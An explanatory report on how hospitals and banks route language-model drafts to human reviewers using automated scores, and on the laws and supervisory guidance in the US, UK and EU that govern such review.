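# Human review and automated scoring of language-model outputs in finance and healthcare

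## How a review pipeline for AI-written text works

A review pipeline is the series of software checks and human decisions that a text written by a language model goes through before it reaches a patient, customer or authority. Hospitals and clinics use language models to draft replies to patients and consultation notes. Banks and insurers use them for credit memos, compliance reports and letters to customers. Many of these organisations have a staff member review drafts, partly because some laws require it, and many use an automated score to select which drafts that person sees.

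A large language model is a program that writes by predicting the next likely fragment of a word, over and over, using patterns from a very large body of earlier text. This procedure does not check whether the result is true. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model with a database. A database search returns nothing when no record matches, whereas a language model always produces something, even when it lacks the knowledge to answer the question. Models sometimes hedge or decline to answer, but how confident or fluent the text sounds is a poor guide to whether it is correct.

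Omissions are even harder to spot than false statements, because the reader has no sentence to check against the record. Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues validate such systems for financial institutions. Their paper, *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), describes software that retrieves the right documents but then leaves out a key condition.

### From request to draft

Two invented cases illustrate the steps. In the first, a 70-year-old woman asks her clinic through its online portal whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. In the second, a bank's monitoring software flags a small import company that deposited $9,300 in cash nine times in two weeks and then wired $80,000 abroad. Each deposit was just under the $10,000 threshold above which US banks routinely report cash. If the bank finds this suspicious, it files a suspicious-activity report, centered on a written narrative, with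 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury.

Software first gathers the input and the relevant records. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes how this worked at a Dutch academic hospital in 2024. A model sorted each incoming message into one of four categories (general, results, medications, paperwork). Each category had its own fixed prompt, and the software added the message and selected fields from the patient's chart, such as age, allergies, medication list and future appointments. The knee question would count as "medications". Suppose the woman's medication list is incomplete. A cardiologist elsewhere started her on a blood thinner last month, but this is recorded only in a scanned letter that the software does not fetch. Taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner can cause serious bleeding.

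The bank has more raw data to process, and it is messier. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes software that condenses transactions, account data and customer identifiers into structured summaries, masks confidential details before any outside model receives them, and ranks the types of crime that the pattern might fit. The model then has to write a narrative that covers who, what, when, where, why and how, as the FFIEC, the council of US federal banking supervisors, expects.

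The draft reply to the patient contains four statements: she can take ibuprofen at the usual dose, should take it with food, should stop if her stomach hurts, and should write again if the knee is no better in a week. The bank's draft also contains four statements: the company made nine cash deposits totalling $87,300, it wired $80,000 to a supplier abroad, it opened its account two years ago, and its owner gave no explanation for the cash.

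### Checks, score and threshold

The pipeline runs fixed checks first because they take little computation and give the same answer every time. These are ordinary software rules for format, forbidden content and arithmetic. In the bank's draft, two digits of the total are swapped. The software adds the nine deposits of $9,300, gets $83,700, and corrects the total. Naik and colleagues' system has rules of this kind for amounts, date ranges, jurisdictions and identities. The reply about ibuprofen passes its checks because the dose is within limits and the drug doesn't conflict with anything on the allergy or medication lists.

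The software then computes a *response score*, a number or label meant to indicate how likely an output is to be wrong, unsafe or non-compliant. One source of such a score is a *grounding check*, which tests whether a source such as a patient record or a filing supports each statement. Chaturvedi and colleagues work through a case in which the source supports three claims out of four. The output scores 0.75, below the organisation's threshold of 0.85, so it goes to a person. The bank's draft would get the same score, because the statement "no explanation" is unsupported: the file holds a note in which the owner attributed the cash to takings at a trade fair. The reply to the patient scores four out of four, since any standard drug reference supports every sentence in it, but it leaves out a sentence it should contain, and the grounding check can't detect omissions because it tests only the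 statements present.

A second source is an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's output against a *rubric*, the written list of criteria. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) prints one judge's instructions, which are to act as a compliance judge, score each criterion between 0.0 and 1.0, and flag only critical violations. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, use two prompts. The first has the model check whether the draft contains any error, including omissions. If it does, the second has the model pick codes from a fixed list of errors and give a confidence and a justification for each. The judge also receives up to five earlier exchanges in which clinicians answered similar messages. These give it some chance of catching the error in the ibuprofen reply, if those clinicians habitually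 asked about blood thinners.

A judge's grade can be read as a probability only if the judge is *calibrated*, meaning that its stated confidence matches actual frequency, so that outputs scored 90% are right nine times in ten. An organisation can establish this only by comparing the judge's scores with marks people have already given the same outputs.

The *routing threshold* is the score at which an output goes to a reviewer instead of straight to its recipient. In *GUIDE* (2026), a system for generating business documents, for example, a judge grades several qualities of each output, and the lowest grade decides what happens to it. The software releases the output if that grade is 4 or higher, sends it to a reviewer if it is 2 or 3, and rejects it if it is 1. Good style therefore cannot make up for a factual error, as it could if the grades were averaged.

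Some outputs should go to a person whatever their score. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) presents a design for medication instructions that requires human review when a text contains safety-critical passages, contradicts the recorded dose, or lacks a warning about a known contraindication. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* identifies urgency, treatment instructions and warning symptoms as the parts of a patient message that need particular care. Under such a rule, a nurse would see the ibuprofen reply despite its perfect score.

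*Coverage* is the share of outputs that go out without individual human review. Prove AI, a software vendor, uses the word differently in its proposed "coverage ratio", which counts the outputs a person looked at.

### The reviewer's decision and what follows it

Drafts that need human review wait in a queue ordered by arrival, deadline or apparent urgency. The reviewer can accept a draft, edit it, reject it, or escalate it to someone with more authority or knowledge. In the Dutch hospital, the clinician saw the patient's message beside the draft and started either from the draft or from a blank reply. The software did not let the clinician send the draft immediately.

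The nurse may accept the ibuprofen reply within seconds, or she may open the scanned letter, change the advice to paracetamol, and ask the pharmacist to correct the medication list. The bank's investigator reads the note about the trade fair and either replaces "no explanation" with the owner's account and the reasons for doubting it, or decides that the fair explains the cash and closes the alert. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, calls the clinician in this role the "final filter" and warns that people do not always review consistently. The *detection rate* measures reviewers' performance as the share of faulty outputs shown to them that they notice and correct.

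At release, the reply appears in the patient's portal, and the bank files its report electronically. Software keeps a log in both cases. Payzun and colleagues propose that it record the prompt, references to the retrieved documents, the model and data versions, any errors, user feedback and evaluation results. For the ibuprofen reply, the log would show that the cardiologist's letter never reached the model, a problem that needs a different fix than a mistake by the model or the nurse.

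Staff then check an *audit sample*, a random selection of released outputs, to estimate the error rate. Random selection matters because most reviewed drafts were sent to review after something looked wrong with them, so they don't represent outputs as a whole.

The last step is to use reviewers' corrections to improve the pipeline. Jerry and colleagues link each reviewer's comment to the requirement it concerns, then use recurring comments to revise prompts, rules and thresholds. The clinic might, for example, have the software fetch recent letters whenever a patient asks about a painkiller. *GUIDE* also uses the drafts that reviewers approve without edits to calibrate the judge, with the aim of sending reviewers fewer drafts over time. However, an unedited approval may mean that the draft was good or that nobody read it properly, and the log entry is the same in both cases.

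### Four positions for the human

People use "human in the loop" for quite different arrangements. Strictly, *human in the loop* means that a person must act on an output before it takes effect. *Human on the loop* means that outputs take effect without approval while a person monitors them and can intervene. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency makes much the same distinction in its *Key terms*. Practice varies more than these two terms suggest, so it helps to distinguish four arrangements.

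| Position | When the person acts | Can prevent | Cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every output | Before each release | Any fault the reviewer notices | Faults in drafts that the reviewer signs unread |
| Review of exceptions | Before release, for outputs that the threshold or a rule selects | Noticed faults among the selected outputs | Faults in outputs with good scores |
| Audit of a sample | After release | Repeats of a fault, once an auditor finds it | Harm from outputs already released |
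| Monitoring with power to stop | While the system runs | Further harm from faults that show up in totals | Single or rare faults |

The nurse is guaranteed a chance to stop the ibuprofen reply only if every output requires approval. This arrangement is also the most prone to *nominal review*, in which a person signs off on an output without the time, information or authority to examine it. If the clinic reviews only low-scoring drafts and has no special rule for medicines, the reply goes out. An audit of 2% of messages has a one in fifty chance of including the reply, probably after the patient has taken the tablets. Auditors also need some distance from the work. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) treats direct control of a system as incompatible with auditing it independently.

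Monitoring uses aggregate figures. Jerry and colleagues have supervisors track the number of alerts, the share of outputs sent to review, and repeated overrides of the same kind, any of which may show that the system has drifted. A single bad message will not noticeably change these figures. datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's data portal, describes people who set a system's limits, audit its results and can suspend it, but do not judge individual cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a similar role "over the loop" and notes that it scales well but detects harm to individuals late. It recommends combining the positions according to the stakes, with individual approval above a certain value or for vulnerable people. The table seems to support this too, since none of its four positions covers the gaps of all the others.

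### How the two cases differ

The clinic can send a correction within minutes, but it cannot undo a dose the patient has already taken. An amended report from the bank will not undo an inquiry that the first version started, and the bank cannot easily repair the customer's standing if it has already closed the account.

Time pressure also differs. The patient is in pain and may act on the first answer she gets, while the clinician fits replies in between appointments. The investigator has time to open the file, at least until alerts pile up. A US bank ordinarily has 30 days to report suspicious activity after first detecting it, according to Naik and colleagues, and up to 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, although cases such as suspected terrorist financing call for immediate action.

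At the clinic, the person harmed is the one who asked the question. At the bank, a false narrative may hurt an innocent customer. The FFIEC also warns that incomplete or disorganised narratives can make further analysis difficult or impossible, so a muddled narrative may shield a guilty customer, and some of the harm falls on victims of crimes that the police never pursue.

The clinic and the bank differ most in how soon an error is discovered. The patient reads the reply. She may write back that she takes a blood thinner, and if she does not, bleeding may reveal the error within days. The company's owner never reads the narrative. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) explains that a bank may discuss the underlying transactions with a customer, and may tell the customer that it is closing an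 account over suspicious activity, but may not reveal that a report exists. The owner might mention the trade fair again in such a conversation but cannot correct a sentence that the bank may not show, so an error in the narrative can last for years. The clinic therefore depends most on checks before release, while the bank also needs audits that go back to the original records.

### Two uses of a score

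A review pipeline can use a score to select which outputs a reviewer sees, and it can also show the score to the reviewer. These uses fail in different ways. When the pipeline uses the score for selection, the reviewer doesn't need to see it, and a faulty output that scores well is released without review. The key measure for this use is *score recall*, the share of all faulty outputs that are sent to a reviewer because of their score.

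A displayed score affects the reviewer's attention. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a screen where physicians review every report, with each case colour-labelled as urgent, attention or stable. The label helps a physician decide where to begin. It can also encourage *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. A reassuring label on a faulty draft may make reviewers less likely to detect the fault, even though they still see the draft.

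Because the ibuprofen reply scored four out of four, a clinic that reviews only exceptions would not check it, and in a clinic that reviews everything, the nurse would see a favourable score alongside it. Zhang and colleagues limit this danger in part by showing evidence with the label. Charts of the patient's data appear beside the sentences they support, the draft states where data are missing, and a fixed rule marks a case urgent if the patient has skipped a critical measurement, whatever the model's estimate. For the nurse reviewing the ibuprofen reply, the date of the last update to the medication list would be more useful than the score.

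## What laws and supervisors require of human review

Few laws require a person to read what a language model has written. More often, a law exempts organisations from some other duty if they carry out human review, or a supervisor recommends review without making it binding. As of December 2026, the firmest requirements concern decisions about individuals, such as refusing a loan or a treatment, and mass communications from brokers to investors. These requirements mostly don't apply to the reply about ibuprofen or the bank's suspicious-activity report, so the clinic and the bank have considerable freedom to raise coverage when their reviewers fall behind.

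### US banks and the gap for generative AI

From 2011 to 2026, US banks managed their models under SR 11-7, guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. SR 11-7 called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the competence, incentives and influence to get a model changed. This applied to the staff who validate a model, not those who read its individual outputs, but it was about as close as US banking supervision came to describing what an effective reviewer needs.

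On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it. The new guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2, excludes generative AI and agentic AI (software that takes actions as well as producing text) because both are novel and changing rapidly, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance is not enforceable even within its scope, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering work, the field in which the example bank uses its monitoring software.

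The exclusion covers some parts of a review pipeline but not others. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates, and fixed rules don't count. If the bank builds a conventional statistical model that predicts, from past corrections, how likely a draft is to be wrong, the guidance would probably apply to that model. It would not apply to the language model that wrote the draft or to an LLM judge that grades it, even though the judge's score and the statistical score do the same job. The agencies plan to request information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI, but that is still far from issuing a rule.

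The OCC has since filled part of the gap with advice to its examiners, the staff who inspect banks. Its bulletin of 4 November, *Super Intelligence* (2026), introduces a framework for evaluating banks' use of "super intelligence". The term, which follows an executive order from autumn 2026, is misleading because it covers everything that US law had called artificial intelligence, including tools that draft letters.

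In the framework, the OCC suggests that a bank may classify each use by the consequences of failure, how much the software can do on its own, and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting. Uses with more serious consequences may warrant less autonomy, more direct oversight and more independent validation.

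The suspicious-activity narrative is hard to place on this scale. It is internal drafting as long as the investigator works on it, but if the investigator signs it unread, the software has in effect written to a government bureau. A bank can also reason in a circle by citing human oversight to put a use in a lower tier, then citing the lower tier to justify spending less on oversight. To prevent this, an examiner has to ask how well the oversight works.

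According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the part of the framework on human controls uses "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" in their usual senses, but specifies that the person on the loop monitors actively, "with authority and practical ability to intervene". Practical ability matters because a supervisor with the authority to stop messages can't use it if the dashboard updates an hour after they have gone out.

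The right level of human involvement may depend on potential consequences, autonomy, reversibility and operating volume. All four affect how valuable review is, but volume also affects how much work it takes. An examiner could treat high volume as a reason for more oversight, because one fault may repeat thousands of times, or as a reason to accept monitoring instead of approval.

Morrison Foerster stresses that the OCC's framework creates no enforceable standards and no new expectations of banks. Most of its provisions describe what a bank "may" do. Banks can still learn from it what an examiner is likely to ask about, and few ignore that. The OCC prepared the framework with AI assistance and states that a human reviewed, edited and approved it, which is the strictest arrangement the framework describes.

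### Brokers

US brokerage firms face a stricter rule that predates language models. Rule 2210 of FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, requires a registered principal (a supervisor who has passed a qualifying exam) to approve each retail communication before the firm uses it. A retail communication is a written message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. Messages that reach 25 or fewer count as correspondence, for which firms can set risk-based review procedures, such as checking a sample after sending.

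In Regulatory Notice 24-09, published in June 2024, FINRA reminded firms that its rules are technology-neutral and apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, it named AI agents that act without human validation and approval as a risk. It suggested that firms log prompts and outputs, record which model version they used, and consider where to keep a person in the loop.

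Rule 2210 works quite well for a newsletter written by a language model, because one principal can read it. The rule is harder to apply to a chatbot, which writes a different answer for each customer. A firm might argue that every answer is correspondence, even if thousands of them contain the same mistake. The rule classifies messages by their number of recipients, which was a sensible proxy for potential harm when each message took a person some time to write.

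### The United Kingdom: responsibility first

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, has long said it will not introduce AI-specific rules. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes firms as pleased with this stance but unsure how the existing rules apply. The rules that matter most for review are the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives answerable for their areas of the business. Those executives must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches. Neither rule requires anyone to read an AI-written letter before it goes out, but the firm is responsible if the letter misleads customers, whether or not somebody read it.

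Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, a report that the FCA's board commissioned, describes how the human role changes as software gains autonomy. It has five stages:

| Human role | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Supports on demand, for example by summarising product terms | Performs the task |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | Refines and contributes |
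| Consultant | Compares options and recommends | Gives guidance and decides |
| Approver | Prepares or initiates actions | Authorises key steps |
| Observer | Acts continuously within set limits | Monitors outcomes |

The approver is a human in the loop, and the observer is a human on the loop. Neither term covers the first three roles, because the person in them still does part of the work. This difference matters to the investigator at the bank, who would know the case after working through the transactions alongside the software but would have to reconstruct it if given only a finished narrative.

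Mills cautions that human oversight "is not a simple safeguard" and that it weakens if reviewers are overloaded, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model's output. Firms therefore need to decide where approval is necessary, what reviewers should see and how to record their challenges, based on the risk of the activity and whether it can be reversed. A record of which sources the reviewer opened and what she questioned gives an auditor evidence of how she checked the output, which a logged approval alone does not.

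*From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, interprets this as a shift from asking whether a human is in the loop to asking whether that person can offer meaningful challenge. It also relays Mills's concern that opaque decisions and models whose performance drifts could make it harder for senior managers to exercise "meaningful human control" and to show that they did. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance it expects from senior managers.

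The FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October, with examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervisory work, contact with the industry and AI testing programmes. LawFuel reports that the examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. They help firms apply existing rules and do not add new ones. Latham & Watkins still expect closer scrutiny, and advise firms to compare their uses of AI with the examples and keep evidence of how they comply. In Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, lawyers warn of supervisory and enforcement action over failings that the FCA detected at more than 200 financial companies.

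On 24 November the regulator added *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*, highlights the duty to communicate transparently with customers. Transparency lets customers judge how far to trust a message, but it does not correct the message before they receive it, as human review can.

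### Patient messages, insurers and medical software

Since January 2025, California's AB 3030 has required clinics, hospitals and physicians' offices to include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human in patient communications that generative AI produces, if they contain clinical information. The disclaimer must tell the patient that AI generated the message. Neither the disclaimer nor the instructions are required if a licensed or certified healthcare provider has read and reviewed the message. The law does not cover messages about appointments or bills.

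If the clinic in the ibuprofen example were in California, AB 3030 would therefore allow it to send the reply without review, provided it included the disclaimer. If the nurse read and reviewed the reply, the clinic could omit the disclaimer. But the law does not define "read and reviewed" and sets no minimum time or information for the review, so a nurse who accepts the draft within seconds has arguably done enough. The patient then gets the wrong advice with no sign that software wrote it. She is worse off than if the clinic had sent the reply unreviewed with a disclaimer, because she may well trust it more.

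A second Californian law, SB 1120, is much stricter. Since January 2025, it has applied to health plans and insurers that use software to judge whether care is medically necessary, a practice that has also led to lawsuits over denied claims. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issues, may make that determination. They must consider the requesting provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The ban targets refusals and delays, so insurers seem to have more room to automate approvals. This makes sense, since a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal can leave the patient without treatment.

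Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that gives recommendations to health professionals doesn't count as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't regulate it. Among other conditions, the software must let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software for a decision about a patient. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly.

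In its guidance on the test, revised in January 2026, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the software's logic and the data behind it, and that the software flag missing or unexpected patient data. The exemption is poorly suited to urgent decisions, because the clinician may have no time to examine the basis for the software's recommendation.

A language model complicates this test. If the draft cites the medication list and a drug reference, the nurse can check both. If the model instead explains its own reasoning, that explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model produced the draft. Even the citations would not have revealed the blood thinner, because the model never received the cardiologist's letter. The part of the guidance that might have helped is the warning about missing data, but only if the software could detect that something was missing. More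 importantly, software can meet the test even if the clinician never reviews the basis for its output, because the test concerns whether she is able to.

### Europe: when a signature does not count

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to a general requirement for human involvement. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A firm can still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if the law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

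Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in final form in 2018, human oversight must be meaningful, so a lender cannot avoid the article through token review. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the software's result without real influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, though the act also relaxes the limits on many such decisions.

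In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score for a woman whose loan application a lender then refused. The agency argued that it only computed the score and that the lender made the decision. The court reasoned that accepting this argument would leave a gap in protection, because the agency would not owe the applicant an explanation and the lender would be unable to give one.

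The reasoning probably extends to some AI-written text. If a language model writes a credit memo recommending refusal, and the loan officer almost always follows such memos, Article 22 may still apply even though the officer signs the decision. A response score is different because it rates text, not a person. Article 22 would also be a poor fit for the two running examples if they took place in Europe. The reply about ibuprofen is advice, not a decision, and the import company is not a natural person, although its owner is.

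The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which few other laws mention by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

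High-risk uses under the EU AI Act include assessing individuals' creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and triaging emergency patients, along with many AI medical devices. A tool that only drafts customer letters will usually not count as high-risk. The act, as adopted in 2024, was to apply to uses such as credit assessment from August 2026 and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, because the technical standards were not ready. A bank therefore cannot assume that Article 14 already applies to its credit tools.

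### What the reviewer must have

These texts differ less in whether they mention a person than in what they demand of that person.

| Text | Force | Competence | Information | Authority | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCC examiner framework | Not binding on banks | Left to the bank | Left to the bank | Monitors need authority and practical ability to intervene | Volume may affect the level of oversight |
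| Mills | Advice to the FCA | Left to the firm | Firm decides what reviewers see | Firm decides how to record challenge | Warning about overload |
| FINRA Rule 2210 | Binding | Registered principal | No list | Approval before use | No minimum |
| AB 3030 | Binding; review lifts the disclaimer | Licensed or certified provider | No list | Not specified | No minimum |
| SB 1120 | Binding | Licensed and competent in the clinical issue | Provider's recommendation, history, circumstances | Makes the decision | No minimum |
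| FDA test | Decides whether software is a device | Health professional | Basis of the recommendation | Does not rely primarily on the software | Urgent decisions fit poorly |
| GDPR Article 22 and guidelines | Article binding, guidelines interpretive | Able to change the decision | All relevant data | Can change the decision | No minimum |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | Law, with staggered start dates | Competence and training | System's capacities and limits | Can override and stop | "Necessary support" |

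The column for time is nearly empty because a legislator cannot know how many minutes a credit memo deserves. But time is the first thing a reviewer loses as volume grows. The bank's investigator could have the right training, the complete file and full authority to reject the narrative, but only forty seconds to review it. The European guidelines come closest to covering this indirectly, because they expect reviewers to consider all the relevant data. Nobody can do that in forty seconds, but a regulator would have to make that argument case by case, probably from the firm's own logs.

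### Does the requirement work?

In May 2026, some financial regulators publicly questioned human-in-the-loop review as a way to govern AI. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, considered overall accountability more important than having a human in the loop.

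There is a good case for holding firms accountable for results instead of requiring review. A firm can carry out a required review without getting the benefit. Accountability for results lets the firm choose the means, whether that is approval of every draft, a larger audit sample or better software. It also puts pressure on the people who set the workload. A nurse who approves a bad reply in four seconds is easy to blame, although someone else decided how many replies she had to review that morning. Ben Green of the University of Michigan made a broader version of this criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies assign to them, and that the policies lend legitimacy to flawed systems.

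An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, proposes testing accountability by asking whether a bank could, without first making a phone call, name the individual responsible for the performance of each AI agent in its critical processes. Naming a committee or department doesn't count.

But accountability comes after the harm, and only if somebody discovers it. Holding an executive responsible for the ibuprofen reply does little for a patient who is already bleeding. The problem is worse for the import company, because an owner who never reads the narrative cannot hold the bank to account for a false sentence in it. When errors are irreversible or stay hidden, a check before release can prevent harm that later accountability cannot remedy. Article 22 also sometimes gives a rejected applicant a person who will listen to her side,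 which an executive's general responsibility for lending does not.

Another argument for keeping the requirement is commercial. A firm that pays for careful review will have higher costs than a competitor that doesn't, and if errors surface rarely or late, holding firms accountable for them may not offset the competitor's advantage.

Compulsory review and accountability are also more connected than the dispute suggests. Executives who must show that they took reasonable steps will often want review records as proof. Freshfields cites an example from the Mills Review in which accountability leads to more human checks. If a firm cannot settle who pays for losses caused by an outside AI agent, it is likely to demand human confirmation at every step of a transaction. A review requirement, in turn, does little unless a named person is responsible for the reviewers' workload. On balance, it seems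 right to keep compulsory review for refusals of care or credit and for outputs whose errors cannot be undone or are unlikely to be noticed, and to rely on accountability for the rest. AB 3030 is the weakest model among these laws because it gives the clinic the full benefit of a review without ever requiring it to show that the review was genuine.

Even a well-equipped reviewer may miss errors. Experiments can measure how many a reviewer catches, but no text in the table requires a firm to do this. But one of the OCC framework's six pillars, assurance, calls for evidence that controls continue to operate effectively, and human review is one of those controls. An examiner could therefore reasonably ask the bank to add a few narratives with known errors to the investigators' queue and report how many were corrected.

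## Deciding which outputs a person should see

If the bank's investigators corrected half of the errors planted in their queue, the examiner would learn how good they are at correcting errors. The bank also needs that rate to decide which narratives they should review, along with the chance that a narrative is wrong, the cost of an error and the cost of a review.

### When a review is worth its cost

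The basic rule comes from C. K. Chow's work on when a character-recognition machine should decline to name a character. Under Chow's *reject rule* of 1970, the machine declines if the probability that its best guess is right is below one minus the penalty for declining, where an error has a penalty of 1. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for declining is 0.2, so the machine answers whenever that probability is above 80%. Researchers now call this approach *selective prediction*.

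In a review pipeline, declining means sending the output to a reviewer. Let p be the chance that the output is wrong. Releasing it has an expected cost of p × C_error. A perfect reviewer would remove that cost but charge C_review, so the pipeline should release the output if p × C_error is lower than C_review. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same threshold for language models that can act or ask a person. If a review costs $4 and an error costs $2,000, only outputs that are more than 99.8% likely to be right should go out unreviewed.

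Real reviewers miss errors. If their detection rate is d, an error survives review with probability 1 − d, and the expected cost of reviewing is C_review + p × (1 − d) × C_error. This is lower than p × C_error, the cost of releasing, exactly when

p × d × C_error > C_review.

Suppose a review costs $4, reviewers catch half of all errors, and each caught error saves $2,000. Reviewing a draft then saves an average of p × $1,000, where p is the probability that the draft is wrong, so the pipeline should send a reviewer any draft with p above 0.4%. Reviewing 1,000 drafts costs $4,000. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, reviewers catch about five of the ten errors and save $10,000, but if the chance is 0.2%, they catch about one error and save only $2,000.

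When reviewers catch a smaller share of errors, fewer outputs are worth reviewing. At a detection rate of 10%, the threshold for review rises to a 2% chance of error. At a detection rate of 0.2% or less, review is nominal and isn't worth $4 even for an output that is certainly wrong.

But a person's d varies with how much they check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model checked drafts with planted errors and could look up a limited number of lines. It caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The first lookup added 32 points, while later ones averaged only eight or nine each. If people are similar, a quick look at the riskiest line in many drafts may catch more errors than a full check of a few.

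Reviewers can also introduce errors into correct drafts. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives a condition much like the one above for software that reads invoices and bank statements, but uses the error rate after review, which counts both the errors reviewers miss and the ones they introduce. If the reviewer in the example also introduced a $2,000 error into one in every thousand correct drafts, the threshold would rise from 0.4% to about 0.6%.

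No single threshold therefore suits every output, as Lonkar points out. If a wrong appointment time costs the clinic $50, it should review appointment messages only when p exceeds 16%. C_error is usually the least reliable number in the formula. If a clinic puts the cost of a bleeding patient at $20,000 instead of $2,000, the threshold drops to 0.04%, and hardly anyone knows such costs to within a factor of ten. This uncertainty is a good reason to keep fixed rules that send some outputs to a person whatever their score.

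The detection rate also differs between drafts. The ibuprofen reply is risky, but the nurse can't correct it without the cardiologist's letter, so having her review the draft alone achieves almost nothing. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) therefore proposes ranking outputs by how likely they are to be wrong, whether a reviewer could fix them, how much harm they would do and how much the review costs. In a test where reviewers could see 20% of answers, this ranking exposed users to about as many wrong answers as ranking by risk alone. It did better on a measure of the exposure remaining after review, but this result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can fix.

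### Ranking and calibration

The formula needs a value of p for each output, and the pipeline has only a response score. The usual way to judge a score is a *risk–coverage curve*. To draw one, an analyst sorts labelled outputs by score, moves the routing threshold from lenient to strict, and plots the error rate among released outputs against coverage. Suppose 50 of a clinic's 1,000 drafts are faulty:

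| Coverage | Faulty drafts released | Error rate among released drafts | Score recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 5% | 0% |
| 80% | 16 | 2% | 68% |
| 50% | 5 | 1% | 90% |
| 20% | 1 | 0.5% | 98% |

If the score were useless for predicting errors, the error rate would stay at 5% at every level of coverage. Lonkar notes that a stricter threshold never raises coverage but may not lower the error rate. If the model is confidently wrong about some type of case, tightening the threshold removes those errors from the released group last.

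Two scores for the same system can have very different curves. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* compares two scores for a diagnostic agent. With a score for how consistently the agent arrived at its diagnosis, the agent could keep 49.4% of cases and be right in 98.9% of them. With the model's internal probability as the score, the agent's best accuracy was 97.6%, and at that accuracy it kept only 22.5% of cases.

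The overall error rate can also hide what kinds of errors remain. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a study of image classifiers, accuracy on one test of gastrointestinal images rose from 68.3% to 85.2% when the software kept only the quarter of images it was most confident about. Most of this gain came from normal images. The software still missed 39% of the abnormal images in that quarter.

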